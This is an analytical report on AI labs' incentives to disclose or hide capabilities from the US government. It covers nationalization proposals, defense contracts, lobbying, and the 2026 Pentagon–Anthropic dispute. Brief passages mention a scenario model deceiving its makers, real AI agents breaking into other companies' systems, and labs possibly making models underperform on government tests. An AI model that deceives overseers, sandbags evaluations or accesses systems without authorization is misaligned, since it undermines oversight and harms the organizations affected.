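The US government paid for nearly all of the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. Investors pay for most AI development. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) puts the largest cloud companies' expected infrastructure spending at $300 billion for 2025 alone, mostly for AI. That was almost 20% of federal discretionary spending. A government that took over the industry would therefore owe very large compensation or face a major lawsuit.

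The US government was the only buyer of the Manhattan Project's plutonium, whereas frontier AI labs sell to businesses and consumers worldwide. A takeover that reserved the best models for government work would cut those customers off. No American company had its own bomb program in 1942, but several labs are now competing in AI, so officials would have to choose between them or force them to merge.

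The comparison works better for know-how. Bomb design and AI training both depend on ideas that a few experts can remember and pass on. Lab researchers told Harris and Harris that some insights could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. Both technologies also attract spies. The Army hid its factory towns from most Americans but did not keep the project from Soviet intelligence. An AGI project would be even harder to hide. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that rivals would notice how much energy it used.

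### Proposals for a national project

Aschenbrenner gave the best-known forecast of a national project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that no startup could be trusted with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and predicted that the government would be running what he called "The Project" by 2027 or 2028. He thought that labs and cloud companies would enter a joint venture with the government more or less voluntarily, perhaps through defense contracts, and that officials would not confiscate the labs. He expected the leading researchers to move to a secure site. Shareholders might profit from this arrangement, but the labs' executives would no longer decide what to build or who could use it.

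In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. It wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the defense secretary to give AI supplies a DX rating, the highest priority under the rules that implement the Defense Production Act. Suppliers must fill DX orders before any order with a lower rating or none. A lab inside the program would therefore get money and faster deliveries of chips, while labs outside it would wait longer for them.

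Harris and Harris, who run the advisory company Gladstone AI, spent a year working out in more detail how a project might operate. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces operators. They deliberately left open whether the government should nationalize the labs, hire them or only subsidize them. But most of the energy, defense and security specialists they interviewed, including some inside the government, doubted that officials could run such a project from day to day. Harris and Harris therefore suggested a partnership in which the Department of Energy supervises and the labs do the technical work. Investors would receive profits from any model the project could sell safely.

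Employees might lose more than investors. Harris and Harris write that proper security for such a project would include checks on relatives and travel, surveillance of staff, and the power to inspect personal phones. The project would exclude researchers who failed the checks. One senior researcher at a leading lab estimated that well over half of its researchers were born abroad, so a lab that joined could lose many of the researchers who made it worth taking over.

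Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson concluded in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that merging the labs would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power in one organization. By contrast, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023) that an international body have the exclusive right to develop advanced AI, with a moratorium for everyone else. This proposal is much harsher for existing labs than the American ones because they would have to stop their most ambitious work.

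### What lab insiders said about talking to the government

The Gladstone report also contains some of the most direct testimony that labs kept information from officials. One former researcher told Harris and Harris that officials had little idea of what the labs were doing, and that labs were trying to stop technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. According to the report, some labs use their policy teams as a "smokescreen", so that officials hear only what those teams and the executives select. Harris and Harris say dozens of people in the labs and in government complained to them privately about this. Many researchers wanted to share their concerns with officials, but their employers would not let them.

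None of this shows that the labs feared nationalization. Companies in every industry refer government officials to their policy teams, and a lab might silence its researchers to protect trade secrets or avoid embarrassment. One former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company neglected security because its leaders expected at most a minor penalty from the government and worried more about falling behind in the race to AGI. He admitted he had no direct knowledge, but if he was right, OpenAI's leaders had little fear of a government takeover.

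The report suggests that labs had poor security to hide as well as capability. A former executive at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, said that if legislators knew how compromised one lab might be, they would have "a significant appetite to shut this all down". Harris and Harris explain that he meant moving the most sensitive research out of the companies. A lab that expected this reaction would have reason to hide its security problems from Congress even while it boasted about its models.

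The testimony is anonymous, and Harris and Harris had reason to emphasize complaints about secrecy because they were arguing for more government access to researchers. The labs were also not hiding everything, since OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) test major models before release. But officials learn little about ongoing research from testing a finished model, and most of the complaints seem to concern that research.

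Some insiders even wanted a government takeover. During a lab tour before Gladstone's earlier report of March 2024, a researcher took Jeremie Harris aside and asked him to recommend nationalizing frontier research, and he was not the only one to ask. About two years later, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic brought the question of nationalization to wide public attention, according to The Cairo Review.

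### Whether a national project would provoke China

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, opposed a national project. They argued that an American race for superintelligence would rely on rivals accepting permanent inferiority, and that China would be more likely to sabotage the project by corrupting training runs, hacking data centers or, in the worst case, bombing them. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and thought a large, conspicuous government facility would be an obvious target.

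Harris and Harris reply that private labs run the same risk. If an American company comes close to superintelligence, they expect China to steal its model and sabotage its computers whether or not the US government is involved, and a company has weaker defenses. This is a good answer to the claim that public ownership creates the danger, since China would care more about what the model could do than about who owned it. It doesn't fully answer the worry about provocation, because a government that announces a race for superintelligence also reveals its intentions, and Harris and Harris want the project to disrupt Chinese AI work from the start, which would invite retaliation.

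The risk of foreign sabotage gives a lab a reason to hide its progress from China, but also a reason to tell American agencies that might protect it. Harris and Harris believe that China often learns more about a lab's progress than American agencies do, because American agencies cannot lawfully spy on American companies, while Chinese agencies can and do. As a result, the Chinese government may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the US government does. A lab that hides its work from US officials may therefore be hiding it from the government most likely to help.

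### The choice in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, the fictional lab OpenBrain has to decide what to tell the government. Early in 2027 it shows its new model to the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the government's AI safety institute, while the public knows nothing about it. OpenBrain does this out of self-interest, because the executive branch is almost the only body that could stop the company, and would probably find out anyway and be angry.

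China then steals the model, and the president's advisers discuss nationalizing OpenBrain. Technology industry leaders warn him that this would destroy what makes the company valuable. He only adds security requirements to the company's defense contract. Months later, a leaked memo reveals that a newer model may be deceiving its makers, and government officials join the company's managers on a committee overseeing the work. In one of the two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

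The scenario is a forecast, so it cannot show how a real lab would behave. But its account of the lab's reasoning is plausible and matches the earlier decision rule, under which a lab should not hide capability if discovery is likely. The government in the scenario also gains control over OpenBrain without owning it, much as Cheng and Katzke expected.

### What the government has set up

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a scientific research program, in November 2025 with an executive order that compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order directed the Department of Energy to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers with federal research data, and to use them to train scientific AI models and run automated experiments. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.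 These organizations take part as suppliers and partners, and they still own their models and compete with one another, so the mission is not the kind of national project that would make a lab fear nationalization.

By September 2026 the administration was under pressure to act on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Company leaders signed an accord at the White House on September 29, promising to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the one-page document deliberately light-touch. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start". He also said that how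 to address the risks was still under discussion, Rugaber and colleagues reported.

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. (Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) Its vice chairs are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office, and it answers to the president and his chief of staff. It will consult consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

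Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, reports that the Force has 120 days, or until about the start of February 2027, to write a report on the technology's risks and opportunities and on how the government handles disclosures of security breaches. It will then recommend how agencies can respond better with the powers they already have. Under its charter, the Force must plan for threats from AI while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". None of this amounts to building AGI or taking over a lab, but the Force could still lead to demands for more information from the companies, especially with the head of the intelligence agencies in charge.

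Clayton also wants the labs to keep going. In September Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown to leave more time for evaluating new models, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Clayton rejected the idea and told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high." Officials who think this way have little reason to punish a lab for reporting progress, but a lab that wanted to slow down might hesitate to show them a breakthrough for fear that they would press it to move faster.

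### The bill that mentions nationalization

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate would create a testing program at the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The program's staff would help Congress judge whether such systems could reach superintelligence or escape human control. Under the bill, they would also propose options for oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case superintelligence "seems likely to arise".

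This would require officials to consider nationalization and write down the options, but it would not give anyone the power to take over a company. Congress would have to pass another law to carry out most of the options. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. That plan would have to include options for dealing with imminent dangers, but the list of its required contents does not repeat the word "nationalization".

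The bill also differs from the Manhattan Project in its aim. The options are for "preventing or managing" superintelligence, so the government might take over a lab to stop it. That helps explain why the bill appeals to people who fear the technology. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, praises the bill as an exciting step that would help the government keep up with rapid change. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

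If the bill became law, it would give a lab a fairly direct reason to understate what its models can do. Officials would use the test results to help decide whether superintelligence was likely, and that judgment would bring the nationalization options under consideration. A lab could try to make its model do badly on the tests, but government testers could ask for the model's code and weights and look for abilities the lab had played down.

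### Which labs would have reason to hide

Most of the American proposals give a leading lab better reasons to reveal its capabilities than to hide them, because if the government intends to pick a winner, looking second best is riskier than looking dangerous. The commission's contracts would presumably go to the companies that looked most capable. Harris and Harris raise the possibility of merging the labs and dividing the revenue according to each lab's value at the time. A lab that expected such a merger would want to advertise its best model beforehand. In *AI 2027*, the companies that lose their computing power are the ones that have fallen behind.

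Leaders who care most about controlling the technology might see it differently, and Szilard's treatment after 1942 would not reassure them. But this group is divided, and Altman has said that AGI might be better as a government project. Labs would have a much stronger reason to hide capability if the United States adopted something like the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 or joined an exclusive international consortium, because a lab outside the official project would have to give up its most important work.

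Current policy is far from that, but it could change quickly. Harris and Harris expect officials to recognize the need for a national project suddenly, perhaps after an alarming demonstration or an attack. So even a lab that trusts the current administration might hold back some details in case a later administration wants to take over.

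## Defense contracts and lobbying on national security

Since 2024 the leading American labs have sought military customers and told the White House that national security depends on their success. A lab that mainly feared what officials might learn about its models would avoid the Pentagon.

### How the labs dropped their limits on military work

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. OpenAI later banned "military and warfare" uses in its terms of use.

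OpenAI deleted its ban on military use in January 2024, saying it wanted to allow national security work such as cyber defense. By December it was working on defenses against drones with Anduril, a weapons maker. Google dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025, saying democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, sees a simpler motive, that both companies want a share of a military budget of nearly $1 trillion.

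Anthropic began offering its Claude models to US defense and intelligence agencies in November 2024, through Amazon and the defense software company Palantir. In June 2025 it announced Claude Gov, a line of models for classified work, and advertised that they refused less often when handling classified material. That month OpenAI gathered its public-sector sales into a unit called OpenAI for Government and announced a Pentagon pilot worth up to $200 million. In July the Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million.

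The list of agreements has grown quickly since then.

| Date | Companies | Agreement or change |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Prototypes for the military, up to $200 million each |
| December 2025 | Google | Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff |
| February 2026 | xAI, OpenAI | Use of their models on classified networks |
| May 2026 | SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle | Use of their technology on classified networks |
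| August 2026 | xAI, OpenAI | Grok and ChatGPT on GenAI.mil |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Pentagon reports moving about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models |

OpenAI signed its February deal just as the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic broke down over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the official announcement of the May deals, allows "lawful operational use" and mentions no other limit.

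### What the contracts require the labs to tell

The Intercept sued for the four companies' July 2025 contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build tools to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They must also brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and what is coming next, and help it forecast the risks of future models. The stated purpose of this information sharing is to avoid "strategic surprise".

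A lab that signs such a contract promises to brief its customer on unreleased models, so keeping quiet about a big advance might break the contract. But the redactions hide how detailed the briefings have to be, and a lab could probably meet a loose requirement with a vague forecast.

A lab can be required to describe a model without being required to hand it over. During a public question session in early 2026, someone asked Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, whether the company's contracts would force it to give the Pentagon access to AGI. According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, she said no and added, "We control which models we deploy."

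The Pentagon has tried to influence how the models it gets behave. One document produced in the lawsuit calls for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely turn down a military request. OpenAI told The Intercept that this was a draft and that it had rejected the wording (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then retracted that. OpenAI did agree in February 2026 to place its own engineers with military units, Biddle reports. Engineers who work with officers every day are likely to tell them things about the models that formal briefings don't cover.

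Congress has learned much less than the Pentagon. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren complained to the defense secretary that his department had given lawmakers almost no details of the contracts. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Warren, 2026), she asked for the full terms of all eight May agreements and why the Pentagon had picked Reflection, a startup that had not yet released a model to the public. The labs were therefore disclosing selectively with the government's help, telling the military about their models while the Pentagon kept the contract terms from the legislators who would have to vote on any nationalization.

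### How small the direct income is

The July 2025 contracts were small relative to most of the labs' sales. OpenAI's pays up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year, which is about 1% of the roughly $10 billion a year the company was making in sales in June 2025. If Anthropic's contract also runs for two years, it would have added about 2% to sales of roughly $5 billion a year in August 2025. For Google's parent company, which had sales of $350 billion in 2024, the figure is about 0.03%. Only xAI, which expected sales of around $500 million in 2025, stood to gain a sizable share of its income. OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales have grown severalfold since, so the contracts are now an even smaller share of their sales.

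Civilian agencies paid even less. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of their chatbots for $1, presumably to get civil servants used to their products. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) found significant growth in federal AI contracts, so the offers may eventually prove profitable.

Favorable policy could be worth far more than any of these contracts. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on American data centers over four years. If faster permits and cheaper loans cut that cost by 1%, the companies would save $5 billion, or 25 times the ceiling of OpenAI's Pentagon contract.

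### What the labs asked the White House for

In early 2025 the White House invited comments on a planned AI Action Plan. The companies' replies are the clearest statement of what they wanted from the government. OpenAI's vice president for global affairs proposed that AI companies voluntarily give the federal government access to their models and knowledge in exchange for "relief" from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year (Lehane, 2025). Companies that took part would get protection from state rules on the safety of frontier models and an easier path to national security contracts.

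| Company | State laws | Energy and permits | Export controls | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Override state rules on frontier models | Faster permits, loans and government guarantees | Keep chips from China, drop limits on friendly countries | Protect AI training as fair use |
| Anthropic | No request | 50 more gigawatts of power for AI by 2027, faster permits | Tighten limits on chips and some model weights | No request |
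| Google | Override state AI laws | New transmission lines, faster permits | "Balanced" controls | Protect AI training as fair use |

Other companies made similar requests. Meta wanted an executive order declaring that training on public data is fair use, and Microsoft wanted a modern electric grid and permits for data centers, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*.

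OpenAI cited competition with China to support almost every request. Lehane argued that state laws help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. On copyright, he wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data while American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over." He asked the government to give AI zones a national security waiver from environmental review, and to use the Defense Production Act to put data centers' orders for turbines, transformers and switchgear ahead of other customers'. Less than a year later, the Pentagon threatened to use the same law against Anthropic.

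Lehane also proposed that the government pay for custom models trained on classified data, and noted that this would probably mean installing the model weights on government premises. A company worried about seizure would be reluctant to suggest this, since the weights are the easiest part of a lab to take.

Anthropic (2025) used China mainly to argue for stricter export controls. It asked the government to stop sales to China of the H20 chip, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. It also wanted high-risk countries to sign anti-smuggling agreements before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. Anthropic found that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the person asking plainly meant harm. Anthropic cited this as a reason for the government to test foreign and American models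 quickly.

The company was equally open about its own technology. It predicted that AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields could arrive by late 2026 or 2027, and urged the government to treat such AI as "a critical national asset". It reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become worryingly better at helping with parts of biological weapons development. It also suggested that the government should require labs to test for such dangers if evidence showed they were critical. Anthropic published these admissions even though, according to the Cairo Review, admissions of this kind are among the things that could push Washington toward a takeover.

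The administration gave the labs part of what they wanted. Its Action Plan of July 2025 promised faster permits and more government use of AI, and Anthropic noted that many of the plan's recommendations matched its own. Lobbying may have had little effect on the permit policy, since the administration already wanted faster permits. Officials blocked H20 chip sales to China in April 2025 but allowed them again in July. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that month to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill, and in December the president told the Justice Department to challenge such rules in court.

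In an October 2025 letter to the White House, OpenAI warned that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with 51 in the United States. It asked the government to set a national goal of adding 100 gigawatts a year and to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers.

### Whether the labs were advertising for protection

Critics say the labs describe their technology as vital and dangerous to win influence and avoid regulation. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies technology companies' power, has argued for years that talk of an arms race with China helps companies resist regulation. Its chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the section of the Pentagon contracts under which the labs forecast the risks of their own products. She calls this a conflict of interest and a "subversion of democratic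 processes", and wants independent experts to judge the risks instead.

The labs answer that both the capabilities and the rivals are real. Anthropic wrote that it had confirmed its findings on biological weapons in exercises with the American and British government institutes that test AI. OpenAI did not exaggerate the strength of DeepSeek's model, since Lehane called it at best equal to several American ones. Khlaaf's evidence also supports the labs' case. She questions their competence because models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' networks during tests, but a model that can do that is a matter for national security.

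Her objection still holds, because a company can describe a danger truthfully and still be the wrong one to judge it. The critics are also right that commercial interests shaped how the labs invoked China. Google and Anthropic both wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, but Google, which rents out computing power around the world, warned that export controls could burden American cloud companies. Anthropic, which has no such business, wanted the controls tightened. If the threat from China had determined their policies, they should have agreed more often.

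Still, the submissions are good evidence against concealment. Whether the labs were being honest, self-serving or both, they wanted officials to take their technology more seriously. They also published what they sent, so they told rivals and the public much the same thing. But they may not have told officials everything, because a lab can advertise its next model in general terms without disclosing the methods behind it.

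### Karp's warning

In March 2026 Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, told a technology conference that the industry was inviting its own nationalization. He argued that AI companies could not both take away white-collar jobs and refuse to serve the military. In *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*, Gioino (2026) reports that Karp feared a "horseshoe effect", in which the left and the right agree on only one thing, that "people in our industry should be nationalized." He said that the workers who lose their jobs would mostly be educated Democrats, and that companies that refused the Pentagon would lose Republican support as well.

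Karp had a commercial reason to give this warning. Palantir supplies the military with software that runs on other companies' models, including Claude, so it would suffer if a lab quarreled with the Pentagon. Palantir has also made service to the state part of its brand. In April it published a manifesto saying that Silicon Valley owed the country "a moral debt" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'*). But Karp also warned people other than the labs that turned down military work. In June he said that technology leaders who boasted about replacing workers were "playing with fire" (Fortune, 2026). By then Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing that the public take stakes in the AI companies.

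Sam Altman was less worried about nationalization than Karp. Around the time of Karp's speech, he said he had thought about it but that it didn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory". He called for a close partnership between governments and AI companies, which was similar to what Karp recommended.

### Cooperation as insurance

In Karp's view, working with the military makes a takeover less likely because it gives officials most of what they would want from owning the lab. Officers who rely on the models have a reason to defend the lab when politicians attack it, and a lab that serves in wartime is harder to portray as disloyal. This protection could be worth far more than the contract itself. In the earlier example, a takeover would cost a lab's owners $300 billion, so lowering its probability by one percentage point would be worth $3 billion, or 15 times the ceiling of a July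 2025 contract.

But cooperation may protect a lab only from officials. It does nothing for people who have lost their jobs, and it could anger voters who dislike military AI, so it addresses only half of Karp's horseshoe. In early 2026, about 950 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to refuse to allow domestic mass surveillance or killing without human oversight. A lab that cooperates whatever the terms risks losing some of the researchers who make it valuable.

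Anthropic's experience also supports The Cairo Review's warning that a military will want control over a model it depends on. The Pentagon relied on Claude for its classified work, but this did not protect Anthropic. When the company insisted on limits, officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act and then labeled it a supply-chain risk. Karp could reply that Anthropic lost that protection by refusing the Pentagon's terms. But officials cared so much about those terms partly because they had no other model ready to use.

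The Pentagon's longer-term response was to seek more suppliers, and it made no move to take ownership of Anthropic. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said in September 2026 that it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports his estimate that 90% of the classified work had already moved. Michael had good reason to make the change sound easy, because his department was fighting Anthropic in court. Even so, moving that much work in just over six months suggests the military can replace a lab faster than it could nationalize one.

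The Pentagon may depend on AI less than its figures suggest. It counted 1.3 million users of GenAI.mil by May 2026, but one official told Vincent that the platform did not let him build agents or connect it to his inbox. He said that with Claude at home he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems.

The argument that dependence leads to takeover is weaker when the military has several suppliers, because the government has little reason to seize a lab that is one of eight. It also has little reason to rescue that lab, so a defense contract offers less protection. The protection is greatest for a lab that the military can't replace, which is also the lab that officials would most want to control.

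The Pentagon's interest in controlling a lab therefore depends largely on how close the lab's competitors are. Michael said that the leading model changes every month, and perhaps every week. If one lab pulled so far ahead that no other could replace it, the Pentagon could no longer protect itself by buying from competitors, and control over that lab would look much more attractive. Such a lab might do best to keep selling to the military while letting officials believe that its rivals were close behind. The briefings in its contract might not reveal its lead, because the Pentagon would have to know what the lab had left out.

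## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to change the terms on which Anthropic supplied its Claude models. The military already used Claude on classified networks, and the dispute was over who would set the limits on that use. Nobody had accused Anthropic of hiding what Claude could do.

### The two limits and the deadline

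Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects its target and fires without a human decision. Anthropic later told a court that the Pentagon had previously agreed to both limits. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept that term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

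The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, as NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports. The disagreement still mattered in practice, because the law may permit more than Anthropic did. For instance, an agency could buy phone location data from brokers and use AI to track large numbers of Americans, and it is unclear whether this is legal. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) summarizes reporting in *The Atlantic* that Anthropic's wish to rule out such tracking was one of the main obstacles in the talks.

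The Pentagon threatened either to invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to change its terms or to designate the company a supply-chain risk. That designation is a finding that a supplier endangers security, and it restricts the supplier's use in federal work. Amodei refused on February 26. He pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since the first treated Claude as essential to national security and the second as a danger to it.

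The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, according to the law firm Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). He made the designation formal in early March, and the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department up to 180 days to remove Claude. The military could therefore keep using Claude for about six months after its leaders had called it a security risk. Officials had chosen the designation over the Defense Production Act.

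### OpenAI's agreement and Altman's remarks

A few hours after the government punished Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks. It accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", but the contract also cites existing laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI, whose red lines were much the same as Anthropic's, said the Pentagon would also let it build technical limits, including software that screens the military's prompts and refuses any that cross those lines.

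Critics doubted that this protected much. Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that the Pentagon can change its own policies whenever it wants. Leo Gao, who works on AI alignment at OpenAI, called the extra provisions "window dressing". OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan replied that Anthropic had relied too much on contract language. By her account, Anthropic had removed some of the usual safeguards from the models it supplied for classified work, which left its usage terms as the main limit on how the models were used.

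Many people inferred a commercial motive, because OpenAI had just won business that its main rival lost. Sam Altman admitted that the deal was "definitely rushed", but said he had wanted to calm a fight that could hurt the whole industry. Kahn writes that the possible harms include the government nationalizing a lab, or forcing one to deliver its technology on official terms. If Altman was being candid, this is a rare case of a lab leader acting openly on a fear of state coercion, and he responded by giving the government more access. The deal did little to calm the fight. Hegseth formalized the designation of Anthropic four days later, and the Pentagon reaffirmed it in June.

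Altman answered questions from the public that weekend, and many of them touched on nationalization. He called it unlikely, but said it had long seemed to him that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project". He also called the designation of Anthropic a frightening precedent and said he hoped the Pentagon would reverse it.

A chief executive who believes the state should perhaps build AGI has less reason to hide progress from it. But Altman spoke a day after signing a defense contract, and his new customer wanted to hear deference to elected officials. His criticism of the designation is better evidence of his views, because it risked annoying that customer. It suggests that even a lab on good terms with the Pentagon worried about what officials might do to it in a later disagreement.

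### The court cases

Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because the Pentagon had issued two designations under two different laws.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Basis of the designation | A law on defense procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
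| First ruling | March 26: judge blocks the designation and the ban on Claude | April 8: court leaves the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

According to MeriTalk, the split meant that in April Anthropic could not get Pentagon contracts but could work with other federal agencies. Defense contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

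Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed the government's whole campaign against Anthropic, including the orders to civilian agencies and the ban on unrelated business with contractors. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she noted that the government had produced only a slim record to justify it. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process beforehand. Huamani's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes her conclusion that they acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Lin also noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with the company after designating it. Her order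 still allows the Pentagon to stop buying Claude.

The Washington case was narrower, concerning only the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its own supply chain. The 2018 law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage or manipulate a product to spy through it, disrupt it or change how it works. To exclude a supplier, the head of an agency must find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said that an obvious less intrusive measure was to stop buying from the company. The government's lawyer answered that the Pentagon had lost trust in Anthropic and had needed to act quickly, and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

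Two of the three judges in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) sided with the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas military operation then under way. The Pentagon was therefore unsure that Claude would perform as needed. Katsas rejected Anthropic's First Amendment claim because, in his view, officials had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term and not for its opinions.

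The two courts disagreed most about motive. Lin's account fits the wider campaign better, because a worry about Claude's reliability in combat is no reason to stop a defense contractor from using it to write advertisements. Katsas did not have to consider that campaign. But it is odd to apply a law about sabotage to a disagreement that the supplier has announced publicly, and his reading of the law would let the Pentagon treat many ordinary product restrictions as security risks.

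On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. By early December neither side had announced a settlement.

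### What the DPA allows

Because officials never carried out their DPA threat, no court has decided what the act allows them to do to an AI model. The president can use it to make a company accept a defense contract and fill it before other customers' orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities, which might mean reserving some of a lab's computing capacity for the military. Officials can also demand information from companies, by subpoena if necessary, and President Biden relied on that power for his 2023 reporting rule. Willful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both.

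Hegseth wanted Claude on different terms, whereas a priority order under the Defense Production Act is better suited to getting more of a product sooner. The rules that implement the act generally let a supplier turn down a customer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were such terms. The government could reasonably have replied that Anthropic had no fixed terms, since it had already rewritten them for national security customers. The government could also have tried the act's allocation power, whose wording lets the president set conditions.

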